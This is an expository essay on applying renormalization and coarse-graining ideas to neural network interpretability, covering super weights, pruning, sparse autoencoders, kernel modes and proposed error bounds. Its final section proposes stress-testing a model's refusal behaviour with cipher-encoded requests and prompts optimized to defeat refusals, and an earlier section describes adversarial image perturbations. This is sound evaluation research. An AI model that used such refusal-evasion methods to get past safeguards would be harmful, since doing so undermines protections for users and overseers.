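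The clusters also stayed together better than random sets of tokens in models with up to 1.4 billion weights. This is good evidence that the clusters reflect patterns in text that several models respond to, but it doesn't show that the models process those patterns in the same way. When Gordon and colleagues searched the larger models directly, they found only 241 to 358 clusters. They suggest they found so few because sampling becomes harder with more weights. Ji and colleagues' trouble at a billion weights makes this explanation plausible.

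### Training that stops before it settles

Trained weights depend on their history, unlike the pressure of a gas at equilibrium. At a learning rate of 0.1, the distance to the floor of a valley in the loss with curvature 1 halves in about seven steps. With curvature 0.000001, halving takes about seven million steps, and training may stop long before then. Engineers usually lower the learning rate during training, which slows movement further. Feng and Tu found that even after the loss had almost levelled off, the weights kept drifting in one direction, which increased the gap between the network's scores for right and wrong answers.

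In the network with two weights, *a* and *w*, very small training steps preserve *a*² − *w*² only without weight decay. With a weight decay of 0.0001 and a learning rate of 0.01, this difference halves about every 350,000 steps. A Boltzmann distribution doesn't depend on the starting weights, so it can't describe a network trained for fewer steps.

### One network instead of an ensemble

Even if training did reach equilibrium, the Boltzmann distribution would describe an ensemble of networks, while an interpretability researcher usually studies one. An average over the ensemble may not describe any network in it. Suppose we train the two-weight network to output 1, and half the seeds lead to weights near (1, 1) and the other half to weights near (−1, −1). Every network then outputs about 1, so the average output describes each of them well. But the average weights are about (0, 0), and a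 network with those weights outputs about 0.

As with a gas, an ensemble average is useful for describing a single network only if the quantity is nearly the same for every member of the ensemble. In the experiments on random seeds, accuracy was nearly the same across networks, but certified robustness was not. *Renormalization group for deep neural networks* averages over possible datasets as well as training noise, so its results are even further removed from any particular network.

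Baker and colleagues sample only around one set of trained weights because they want to study a specific network. Their ensemble therefore consists of slightly altered copies of that network, and its averages are informative only if the copies work in much the same way as the original. Ji and colleagues checked that their copies made nearly the same predictions, but only on strings of brackets.

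## Which small details can a task-trained network not do without?

In physics, a detail is irrelevant if its effect shrinks as we repeat a renormalization step. This happens in magnets partly because every spin follows the same simple rule. In a neural network, by contrast, training adjusts each weight separately to improve performance on a task, so the network may depend on small details that we could not identify from a general argument.

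### Why physical theories need so few numbers

Roberts explains the simplicity of physical theories by counting the interactions they might contain. In the most general theory of N parts, every group of two or more parts can have its own interaction. That gives about 2ᴺ couplings, and measuring all their strengths would require nearly every possible experiment. The finished theory would be little more than a list of results.

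Successful theories are much more restricted. The table shows how the count falls for 20 parts. Each row keeps the restrictions of the rows above it.

| Restriction | Approximate number of couplings | With 20 parts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2ᴺ | 1,048,576 |
| At most k parts interact at once | Nᵏ/k! | 200 if k = 2 (exactly 190) |
| Only neighbours on a d-dimensional lattice interact | N × d | 40 if d = 2 |
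| The interaction is the same everywhere | does not grow with N | 1 for the Ising model |

A fully connected layer lacks the last two restrictions. If two successive layers have 20 neurons each, there are 400 weights between them, and training sets each one separately. If each neuron received signals from only three neighbours, there would be 60 weights. If every neuron also used the same three weights, there would be only three to set.

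Some architectures restore part of this structure. Convolutional networks apply the same small set of weights across an image, and transformers use the same weights at every position in a text. But at each position, a transformer's weights can still connect every coordinate of the activations to every other.

Even the limit on group size is doubtful. A neuron adds up its inputs and then applies a nonlinear function, so its output can depend on all 20 inputs jointly. Roberts says that universality in the physicist's sense explains why only small groups interact, but not why the members of a group are close together in space. Even with a universality argument for networks, we would therefore still need a notion of neighbours. "Nearby" could mean adjacent pixels or tokens, links in the structure of language, or similar activations, as Greenspan and colleagues point out, and these meanings need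 not agree.

Roberts hopes to find variables in which a network's description is sparse, because the tasks that networks learn must have structure. There are 512 black-and-white images with nine pixels, and about 10¹⁵⁴ ways to sort them into two classes. If every way were equally likely, a learner could do no better than memorize, yet networks do generalize. This is a good reason to look for such variables, but it doesn't imply that they are averages over many neurons, or that a person could understand them.

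### Units with different jobs

A plain average works for argon because its atoms are interchangeable. Suppose instead that a translation network has one neuron with activation 1 on French text and 0 on German, and another that does the reverse. The mean of the two activations is 0.5 on every French or German input, so this macro-variable is constant and contains no information about the language.

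Measuring the average effect of removing each neuron doesn't help either. If half the text is French and half is German, and the network fails on all the French without one neuron and on all the German without another, removing either neuron lowers accuracy from 100% to 50%. The two neurons therefore get the same score, even though someone who translates only from French needs just the first.

Neurons in a trained network can have distinct roles, so they aren't interchangeable like identical molecules. Swapping two neurons along with all their incoming and outgoing weights leaves the output unchanged, but only because this changes nothing except the order in which we list them. If one neuron responds to French and another to German, swapping their activations while leaving the weights in place makes the network treat French as German. For the same reason, the four-number description of learning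 by Zhou and colleagues stopped working when individual neurons began to specialize.

Discarding activations that hardly vary is another shortcut that can fail, because the effect of a direction in activation space also depends on the weights applied to it. Greenspan and colleagues take low-variance directions as a sign that many directions are small fluctuations irrelevant to the network, but such a direction can still matter if those weights are large.

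For example, suppose an output depends on two independent activations. The first has a standard deviation of 10 and an output weight of 0.01, and the second has a standard deviation of 0.1 and an output weight of 10. The first accounts for 99.99% of the variance in the activations, but its contribution to the output has a standard deviation of only 0.1. The second's contribution has a standard deviation of 1, so discarding it removes 99% of the variance in the output.

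### Changes too small to see

The difference between typical and carefully chosen changes matters even more for a network's inputs. A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels consists of 150,528 numbers. Suppose a network computes a score as a weighted sum of these numbers, with weights that are all the same size, some positive and some negative. If we randomly raise or lower each number by a small amount ε, most of the effects cancel, and the score typically changes by ε times the size of a weight times 388, the square root of 150,528. If we instead raise the numbers with positive weights and lower those with negative weights, nothing cancels and the change is 388 times as large.

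In 2014 Ian Goodfellow and colleagues used this kind of reasoning to explain *adversarial examples*, inputs with tiny changes chosen to make a network fail. In their best-known example, an image classifier labelled a photograph a panda with 58% confidence. After they changed each pixel by less than 1% of its range, in the direction that most increased the loss, the picture looked the same to a person, but the classifier labelled it a gibbon with 99% confidence.

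Real classifiers are not linear, but over such small changes they are often close enough to linear for the argument to work. An experimenter who tested only random noise would wrongly conclude that pixel-level detail of this size is irrelevant. The same conclusion would be safe for a gas, because nobody can choose the velocities of 10²² molecules. Since people can choose the pixels of an image, a description that is accurate for typical disturbances may still fail badly when someone is trying to mislead the network.

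### Removing a single weight

A network can also depend on one particular weight. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, set one of the roughly seven billion weights in the language model Llama-7B to zero. They measured accuracy on seven tests and *perplexity*, roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing among. They compared the result with that of removing the 7,000 largest of the other weights.

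| Llama-7B | Average accuracy | Perplexity on Wikipedia text |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 70.1% | 5.67 |
| Without the one "super weight" | 35.1% | 1,211 |
| Without 7,000 other large weights | 69.2% | 6.08 |

Without the super weight, the model produced gibberish. Given the prompt "Summer is hot. Winter is", the original model predicted "cold" with a probability of 81.4%, while the damaged model's top prediction was "the", at 9.0%.

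The super weight is in an early layer, where it multiplies an already large activation and produces an enormous one. Each later layer adds its output to what it receives, so this *massive activation* persists through most of the network. When Yu and colleagues removed the weight but restored the activation, the model regained about 43% of the lost accuracy, so the weight must also act in other ways.

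The massive activation has almost the same value for every prompt, so its variance across prompts is close to zero. This makes it a more extreme case of the problem with discarding low-variance activations. Replacing it with its average should do little harm, but replacing it with zero removes a value that later layers depend on. A claim that an activation is dispensable therefore has to specify what replaces it.

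Later research confirmed that removing super weights can badly damage a model, but not how common such weights are. In *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026) removed between one and six weights that Yu and colleagues had identified in each of five models, and perplexity rose by a factor of several hundred or more in every model. In five other models, removing the two largest weights in the relevant layers had no measurable effect. This doesn't support their conclusion that super weights aren't universal, because they chose those weights only by size. Yu and colleagues had found super weights from spikes in the activations, and the super weight in Llama-7B isn't the largest.

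Many recent language models use a *mixture of experts*, in which each token passes through only a few of many subnetworks, called experts. *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* reports that removing just three of the 6,144 experts in one such model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, makes it produce repetitive and uninformative text.

In a company blog post, *Language models are getting harder to kill*, Wesel (2025) informally tested four of these models by removing candidate super weights. Only Qwen3 stopped writing coherently. The other three may have critical weights that the test didn't find, since large activations remained after Wesel had removed all the candidates.

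### Is the fragility necessary?

Massive activations do not seem necessary for a good language model. In *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026) trained models with seven billion weights from scratch and varied their *normalization*, the step that rescales activations before or after a layer. The standard design had a perplexity of 10.1 and a largest activation of 3,818. Normalizing each layer's output as well reduced the largest activation to 520 and gave a perplexity of 9.8. Another design reduced it to 92, with a perplexity of 10.0.

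Other changes to the architecture have similar effects. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) cites an earlier finding that massive activations do not form if the designer adds adjustable constants that can do the same job. In *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* (2026), adding a gate to the attention layers reduced massive activations in two smaller models.

Sun and colleagues explain what the activations do in the standard design. In the seven models they examined, over 98% of the tokens in the vocabulary produce a massive activation when they come first in a text. Normalization turns these different tokens into almost the same list of numbers, which the attention layers can use as a fixed reference point that the model's designers did not provide.

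Networks with nearly equal perplexity can organize their computation in very different ways. Ordinary training lowers the loss of the intact network and never tests what happens if one weight is removed, so there is no reason to expect it to prevent this kind of fragility unless the architecture happens to do so. It remains to be tested whether models without massive activations can survive the removal of any single weight.

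### How much detail is dispensable?

Most individual weights matter very little. Subramanian and colleagues cite a 2023 result by Jaiswal and colleagues that one can remove 30–50% of the weights of a pretrained transformer without retraining it. The usual method, *magnitude pruning*, removes the smallest weights. *A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models* also accounts for activations, since a weight of 0.1 multiplying an activation of 50 contributes ten times as much as a weight of 1 multiplying an activation of 0.5.

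Some networks can also do without whole layers. In 2024 Andrey Gromov and colleagues removed up to about half the layers of some open language models, retrained the models a little, and found only a small drop in scores on question-answering tests. Each layer adds its output to its input, so when a layer is removed, its contribution is lost but its input still reaches the next layer.

A network can also work with heavily rounded weights. Engineers commonly use 16 bits per weight, which allows 65,536 different values, while four bits allow only 16 values. OpenAI stored most of the weights in its open-weight gpt-oss models, released in 2025, in about four bits each.

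Rounding errors are usually mostly unrelated to the signs of the activations they multiply, so they tend to cancel in a long sum. But one outlier can make rounding much less accurate for a whole block of weights. If the weights in a block lie between −0.1 and 0.1, the 16 levels are about 0.013 apart. Adding one weight of 2 widens the spacing to 0.14, and every other weight in the block rounds to either −0.1 or 0.04. Yu and colleagues found that simple rounding works much better if one stores the super weight separately and caps the other outliers at a smaller value. The network can therefore tolerate considerable distortion even in large weights, as long as the few critical ones stay accurate.

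OpenAI also ran the later stages of gpt-oss training with the weights already rounded. A network can become robust to a disturbance that is present during training, because weights that work only at full precision produce a higher loss when rounded.

### Dispensable for which purpose?

Each of these results concerns a particular behaviour, set of inputs and kind of change, so they don't contradict one another. In the language model OLMo-7B, removing two weights raised the perplexity from 9.59 to 42,024, but accuracy on a multiple-choice science test fell only from 73.3% to 60.5%, far above the 25% expected from guessing. A model can be unable to write a sentence and still give the correct option a higher probability than the others. Wesel found that Qwen3 also wrote nonsense without its super weights but still scored above guessing on multiple-choice questions.

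The choice of test inputs can hide an important detail. Suppose a group of weights is needed for only one input in 10,000. Removing those weights lowers average accuracy by at most 0.01 percentage points, even if the network then gets all of those inputs wrong. A random test of 1,000 inputs has a 90% chance of containing none of them. If the rare inputs are, for example, requests the network should refuse, an average over ordinary text is the wrong test.

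Which details matter also depends on the kind of change being made. Subramanian and colleagues tried to improve the smaller OLMo-1B by training only the 4,096 weights they ranked as most important by size. Its accuracy fell from 60.7% to 26.3%. Training 4,096 randomly chosen weights in the same kind of layer raised it to 64.2%, though they ran this comparison with only one seed. A ranking of which weights to keep therefore doesn't show which ones to train. Similarly, in Wang and colleagues' two-weight network, changing the weights from (1, 1) to (2, ½) doesn't affect the current output but changes how fast the network learns.

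Pruning experiments show only that a network tolerated certain changes on certain tests. Unlike a renormalization calculation, they give no reason to expect the network to tolerate changes that nobody has tried.

### Autonomy by design

Selection for a purpose can also make details irrelevant that would otherwise matter, as in digital circuits. Suppose a circuit represents 0 as zero volts and 1 as one volt, and each stage adds random noise of about 0.05 volts. If 100 stages only passed the voltage along, the noise would build up to about 0.5 volts and make the signal unreliable. A digital stage instead outputs a clean 0 if its input is below 0.5 volts and a clean 1 if it is above. An error then requires a single stage to add noise at least ten times the typical size, which has a probability of about 10⁻²³ if the noise is Gaussian.

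The bits in such a circuit have closure because every stage removes the noise before it can accumulate. This requires a designer or a selection process that favours circuits with this property, but it doesn't require a huge number of interchangeable parts or a system close to a critical point.

In *Software in the natural world*, Rosas, Geiger and colleagues (2024) use computers as a general model of macro-level autonomy. When a program executes c = a + b, the value of c depends on a and b but not on the spins of the electrons in the transistors. The paper defines three kinds of closure that would let us recognize the same autonomy in a system nobody designed.

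A macro-level has *informational closure* if its own history predicts its future as well as the full history of the micro-states does. It has *causal closure* if, after grouping micro-level histories that lead to the same macro-level future, we can tell from the macro-level history alone which group the system is in. *Emergence* (2025) describes this more simply as being able to control a system at the macro-level without any lower-level information. Rosas and colleagues prove that the two conditions are equivalent, but the result guarantees control only if the micro-level description is complete. A complete description is easier to get for a network than for a brain, because an experimenter can record every activation in the network.

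The states of the simplest machine that reproduces a system's behaviour are the causal states that Shalizi and Moore use. A macro-level is *computationally closed* if we can get its simplest machine by merging states of the micro-level's simplest machine. Informational closure implies computational closure when the macro-variables depend only on the present micro-state, but the reverse does not hold.

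To find closed levels, we can look for causal states that merge exactly, as A and B did in the original three-state Markov chain. Some closed levels are trivial, like the merger that behaved like a biased coin. Rosas and colleagues can identify these because the corresponding machine has only one state.

They also suggest why living things might have closed levels. Warming a glass of water is much easier than changing the momentum of one chosen molecule in it. An organism that can regulate itself through large-scale variables therefore needs far less effort than one that must manage each molecule individually.

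A network with super weights could still have this kind of autonomy. Changing one bit of a program can crash it, even though the hardware protects the program from noise in the transistors. A trained network's weights are like the program, and its activations are like the changing contents of a computer's memory. The activations might have a closed macro-level while the weights stay fixed, even if changing one weight would destroy that level.

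### Does training create closed levels?

*Algorithm Development in Neural Networks* (2025) describes a small case in which training appears to do this. A recurrent network, which updates an internal state as it reads, receives a string of 0s and 1s and must report whether the number of 1s so far is odd or even. Two states are enough, because the current answer and the next digit determine the next answer. A network that used a separate state for every string of up to ten digits would need 2,047 states.

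During training, these networks merge internal states that had been separate, and they suddenly begin to generalize fully. Once all the states that stand for "even" respond to further digits in the same way, it no longer matters which string led to them. Merging also occurs in other tasks that a simple machine with a few states can perform. It is less clear how far this extends to transformers. Their attention patterns show similar merging, but earlier research found that transformers do not fully generalize to parity problems of arbitrary length.

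We know the correct macro-variable for parity in advance, but nobody knows the corresponding variables for a language model. *Understanding, Predicting, and Steering LLM Behavior via Representational Effective Theory* (2026) proposes that a macro-level description of a language model should discard irrelevant detail, have closed dynamics and be useful in practice. Its macro-states are summaries learned from the model's activations. If such a summary is closed, this may be partly because the fitting procedure found a variable that was easy to predict. Researchers could check this by fitting a summary to an untrained network in the same way. If training creates the closed level, only the trained network should have a summary that is both closed and informative about the task.

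They could then swap the remaining detail between the activations of two inputs that share a macro-state, and check that the later macro-states stay the same. The test is stronger if the swap creates combinations that ordinary inputs never produce. A network that works like a digital circuit should also correct small errors, so a disturbance that leaves the macro-state unchanged should fade in later layers. Fading alone would not be enough evidence, because random ReLU networks also lose distinctions between inputs with depth. Differences in the macro-state would also have to survive.

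## Can renormalization supply a method of interpretation?

A macro-description of a network has to be proposed before we can test whether it has closure. In February 2026, Greenspan and colleagues set out a programme for finding such descriptions, called *scale-aware interpretability*. An analyst would order a network's details from fine to coarse, remove the finest, and track what the removal changes. Theirs is a position paper with no experiments, so the evidence has to come from narrower methods that fit the programme.

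In what Greenspan and colleagues call *implicit* renormalization, a network itself organizes information by scale, during training or while processing an input. A language model, for example, may track the topic over many pages but grammar over only a few words at a time. An analyst performs *explicit* renormalization afterwards, for example by grouping neurons into clusters. The analyst's tool has a cutoff, the finest detail it is meant to describe, which should not be finer than what the network has learned. If a network treats all physicists alike, a tool that assigns each physicist a separate feature is describing distinctions in the data that the network does not make.

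### The proposed guarantee

In an explicit scheme, the analyst supplies a set of features, which can be any quantities computed from the network's inputs, weights, activations or gradients. She also supplies a scale that orders the features, and a cutoff on that scale. She then chooses an observable, such as the probability that a model refuses a request, and an error budget, which is how far she will let the observable move. The scheme returns a smaller set of features, which may still be large, ranked by their contribution to the observable, and a bound on the influence of everything it dropped.

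Greenspan and colleagues want a guarantee that, given the coarse description, changes confined to the discarded part cannot move the observable by more than ε. Suppose the observable is a weighted sum of activations and we discard 900 of them, each with a weight of 0.001 or −0.001. If each can change by at most 0.1, the observable can move by at most 900 × 0.001 × 0.1 = 0.09. Independent random changes of the same size mostly cancel and typically move it by only 0.003. With ε = 0.01, the description is safe against random changes but not against carefully chosen ones. The limit of 0.1 is necessary because without a limit on the discarded activations, the observable could move by any amount.

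Greenspan and colleagues would like a strict bound but think a probabilistic one is more achievable. A strict bound can easily be too loose to use in a deep network. If each of 20 later layers can enlarge a difference by a factor of up to 1.5, the bound grows about 3,300-fold, even if no real input comes close to it. Several of the co-authors work at the research organization Principles of Intelligence. Its summary of an April 2026 workshop, *Statistical Physics for Ambitious Interpretability*, gives the aim as "high-confidence, statistical guarantees", which is closer to a probabilistic bound.

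The programme also requires *hierarchical conditional independence*, which is conditional irrelevance at every level of detail. At each level, the coarse variables should contain everything in the next-finer variables that matters for the observable. An analyst could then remove detail in stages and add up the errors. If each of five stages changes the observable by at most 0.01, all five together change it by at most 0.05. In physics, local interactions usually keep the levels separate, and a network would need some substitute for those interactions.

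Causal abstraction already relates a detailed model to a simpler one. Greenspan and colleagues say their framework would add a scale, a flow from one abstraction to the next, and quantitative bounds on when the abstractions hold. The bounds would be the biggest advance, because the average mismatch can be tiny even when a few interventions produce very large errors.

### Dictionaries of different sizes

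An analyst using a sparse autoencoder can easily vary the level of detail by choosing the size of the dictionary. A single feature that responds to scientists in general in a small dictionary may split into separate features for Einstein, Turing and Goeppert-Mayer in a larger one. Greenspan and colleagues compare this *feature splitting* to running renormalization in reverse, because it separates things that looked identical at a coarser resolution.

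Whether an analyst can safely merge the features again depends on which observable the analyst wants to predict. Suppose a model is continuing a biography, and we replace the Einstein feature with the Turing feature but keep "scientist" active. The probability that the next sentence mentions research might hardly change, but the probability of "Ulm", Einstein's birthplace, should drop sharply. "Scientist" would then be a good macro-variable for predicting the mention of research but a poor one for predicting the birthplace.

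Dictionaries of different sizes don't form a true renormalization sequence, because the analyst usually trains each one from scratch instead of computing the small one from the large one by a rule. A "scientist" feature in the small dictionary therefore need not be the sum of the features that supposedly make it up in the large one. In *absorption*, for example, a specific feature takes over some of the cases that a general one should cover, so "scientist" may fail to activate on Einstein.

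Matryoshka sparse autoencoders partly solve this by nesting the dictionaries, so that each small dictionary is the first part of a larger one. The small dictionaries mostly learn coarse features, and the larger ones add finer features. Another variant selects features one at a time, each time taking the one that best explains what is left of the activations, and the first features it selects also tend to be coarse. Greenspan and colleagues think this agreement strengthens the case that the order from coarse to fine is a property of the network. But both methods choose early features to explain as much of the activations as possible, which favours broad features regardless of how the network uses them. Greenspan and colleagues also say that dictionary size alone does not define a scale in their sense.

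### Cutting off the modes of a kernel

The neural tangent kernel offers another way to order features. It is a table that compares the gradients of the network's output for every pair of inputs. Each mode of the table is a pattern of values across the inputs, and its eigenvalue measures how strongly a training step can change the output in that pattern. An analyst coarse-grains by approximating the network's function with only the modes that have large eigenvalues. Raising the eigenvalue cutoff gives a coarser approximation.

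The lazy limit fixes this kernel before training, but one can also calculate it for a network that has learned features. *Feature Identification via the Empirical NTK* (Lin, 2025) tested whether the kernel's leading modes match features already known to be in such a network. Lin, a co-author of the February 2026 programme, trained a network with 512 hidden neurons on addition modulo 29. After training, such a network represents the numbers a and b as waves at 14 frequencies, and combines them into waves that depend on a + b and a − b. Each set of waves has a sine and a cosine at every frequency, so it spans 28 dimensions.

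The eigenvalues dropped sharply after the 56th mode and again after the 112th, as expected if each block of 56 contained two sets of waves. On a scale where 28 means perfect overlap, the first block scored 27.54 with the waves in a, and the second scored 26.53 with the waves in a + b. Random directions scored about 1.8.

The first block already matched the waves in a and b before training, so this match isn't evidence of learning. The second block's match with the waves in a + b developed during training and grew fastest around when the network began to answer new sums correctly.

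Lin found similar matches in a small transformer that uses only a few frequencies, which depend on the seed. The leading five modes from several sets of weights scored between 3.86 and 3.90 out of 4, while random directions scored at most 0.16. In Gemma-3-270M, a small pretrained language model, the leading modes matched grammatical features such as parts of speech better than the same number of principal components did. (Principal components are the directions in which activations vary most.)

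These scores show that known features lie among the leading modes, but not that the network would give the same answers without the other modes, which the guarantee requires. The sharp drops may also occur only in simple tasks. Ji and colleagues found no gap between large and small curvatures of the loss in a language model with a billion weights, and those curvatures depend on much the same gradients as the kernel.

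Unfamiliar inputs are another problem. Lin scores a new input on a mode by summing its kernel values with the original inputs, each multiplied by the original input's value in the mode. A new input whose kernel values are all near zero therefore scores near zero on every leading mode, whatever the network does with it.

### Groups of inputs and missing gaps

The blog Fruit of Preterition proposes using the tangent kernel to sort inputs into groups. The method converts the kernel into a similarity score between 0 and 1 for each pair of inputs, then defines a random walk in which steps between similar inputs are more likely. If the inputs form tight groups, the walk stays in one group for a long time before crossing to another.

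For example, suppose four inputs form two pairs, with a similarity of 1 between each input and itself, 0.8 within a pair and 0.05 between pairs. Each input's similarities add up to 1.9, so the walker crosses to the other pair with probability 0.1/1.9, or about once every 19 steps. The eigenvalues of the table of step probabilities are 1, 0.89, 0.11 and 0.11. As the walker moves, a pattern fades slowly if its eigenvalue is near 1 and almost at once if its eigenvalue is small. Two eigenvalues come before the large gap between 0.89 and 0.11, so there are two groups.

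The method then gives each input a degree of membership in each group, because some inputs may lie between groups. Finally, it calculates the probabilities of moving between groups, which define a smaller random walk that we can coarse-grain again.

The blog treats eigenvalues that decline without a gap as a sign that no coarse description is trustworthy. This warning is useful, but it applies only to descriptions that sort inputs into groups. Suppose 12 inputs lie on a ring, like the hours on a clock, and the walker stays put half the time and otherwise moves to a neighbour. The eigenvalues are 1, 0.93, 0.93, 0.75, 0.75, 0.5 and so on, with no clear gap, and any division of the ring into groups would be arbitrary. But position on the ring is an excellent macro-variable, and networks trained on clock arithmetic use something very like it. The two modes at 0.93 are the sine and cosine of that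 position, so keeping the leading modes would preserve it even though clustering would not.

Even a clear gap shows that some inputs have similar gradients, which the blog accepts is only a correlation. To show that a group of inputs shares a computation, an experimenter would have to intervene on the network.

Fruit of Preterition also suggests finding groups of weights by first grouping the inputs and then looking within each input group. One weight may work with certain others when an image shows a 3 and with different ones when it shows an 8, so averaging over all images would blur the groups of weights together. If they are no clearer within each input group than across all images, averaging was not the problem. The blog reports no experiments.

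### Reservations and objections

Greenspan and colleagues doubt that any single scale they can now measure is the right one. They expect the right scale, if it exists, to combine several. They also don't know how to rescale a network after removing detail. In physics this step amounts to a change of units, but the numbers in a network have no units. The choice of rescaling matters because it can determine which quantities grow and which shrink, as in the attempt to merge neurons in a grokking network.

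They also see no fundamental reason why networks should have fixed points. They expect that repeatedly removing detail would eventually leave only meaningless noise, so they would stop at the scale where they measure the observable. A bound for one network doesn't require a fixed point, but without a fixed point, an analyst has little reason to expect the same bound to hold for the next network.

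Another danger is a *dangerously irrelevant* term, which shrinks under renormalization but cannot be set to zero. Suppose a magnet's free energy is −m² + um⁴, where m is the magnetization. The free energy is lowest when m² = 1/(2u), so reducing u from 0.01 to 0.0001 raises m from about 7 to 71. If u is zero, the free energy has no minimum and m grows without limit, so an analyst cannot safely discard the um⁴ term just because u is small.

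Greenspan and Dmitry Vaintrob had argued for importing methods from field theory in an earlier forum post, *Renormalization Redux*. One commenter, a field theorist, objected that they had not named a *regulator*. Some calculations in quantum field theory give infinite answers, and a regulator makes them finite, for example by ignoring momenta above a cutoff. Physicists then adjust the theory's constants so that its predictions don't depend on the cutoff. The commenter asked what would serve as a regulator in a network, and why it would be justified. The replies pointed out that in systems made of discrete parts, one can choose fairly freely how to group the parts into blocks. They suggested the ratio of depth to width and a limit set by the data as possible cutoffs, but left open how the two are related and did not justify either.

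Another commenter asked whether the approach assumes that networks are too uniform. Given chemical measurements from every point in a tiger, the method might recover the tiger's overall thermodynamics, but could it find the different tissues? The reply compared a network to a metal with impurities. Physicists can treat the nearest few impurities individually and average over the distant ones, so an analyst might describe a few circuits in detail and treat the rest as background. But physicists can use distance to choose which impurities to treat individually. In a network, one weight in an early layer can disrupt everything after it, so the analyst needs another way to choose which circuits to describe in detail.

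A third objection was that nothing inside a network determines which details matter. If a language model wandered off topic and then returned, we might be happy to ignore the digression even though it changed many of the model's predictions. This point in effect still holds for the 2026 programme, because the analyst has to choose the observable, and the guarantee covers only the behaviours she thought to include.

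The same commenter noted that a language model takes its own output as input, so small errors can accumulate. If discarding detail shifts only 0.1% of the probability to different tokens at each step, the chance that the answer differs somewhere from the original can reach 63% over 1,000 tokens.

Even the direction of the flow is open to dispute. Greenspan described training as a flow from coarse to fine, because the network gains detail. Brill, who later co-authored the programme, objected that a network compresses its inputs, so the flow should run from fine to coarse. Greenspan replied that training can add detail while the layers remove it, and that the direction depends on the definition of scale.

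### Testing for separation of scales

Some researchers have moved away from such ambitious goals. Google DeepMind's interpretability team, for example, now favours problems where it can measure progress with proxy tasks. The proposed guarantee is also measurable, and researchers could test it on a trained model.

Suppose a language model refuses harmful requests, and the observable is the log-odds of refusal. The experimenter sets ε to 0.1 in advance, which allows a 50% chance of refusal to rise to at most 52.5%. She ranks the model's features using ordinary text and compares descriptions that keep the top 100, 400, 1,600 and 6,400. She also measures how large the discarded part of the activations usually is, and uses this to limit the changes she tests.

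For each description, she holds the kept features fixed and changes the rest. She can swap the discarded parts of two inputs whose kept features match, or add random changes up to the limit. She should also search for the most damaging change within the limit, because random changes may miss a failure, as in the example with 900 activations. A single change that moves the log-odds by more than 0.1 disproves the bound, but failing to find one doesn't prove it.

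If the model has separate scales, the largest change she can produce should drop sharply at some cutoff, and keeping more features beyond that should make little difference. A gradual decline would mean the cutoff is arbitrary. She should repeat the test with the same number of principal components, and again with the same number of random directions, to check that her features do better than either.

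The harder test uses inputs unlike the training data, such as requests in a newly invented cipher or prompts optimized to prevent refusals. She keeps the same features, cutoff and limit. If the discarded part of a new input exceeds the limit, the guarantee doesn't apply, but she can at least tell from the excess that the input is unusual. It is worse if the discarded part stays within the limit but still moves the log-odds by more than 0.1, because she gets no warning.

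Greenspan and colleagues list several possible causes of a failure, including a wrong ordering of features, a cutoff in the wrong place, a mistaken measure of relevance and a dangerously irrelevant feature. Starting with a small network trained on artificial data with a known hierarchy would help to tell these causes apart, and they also recommend this for developing the theory.

If 10,000 new inputs produce no failures, the experimenter can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 0.03% for inputs drawn in the same way. This bound doesn't apply when someone deliberately searches for a prompt that fails.
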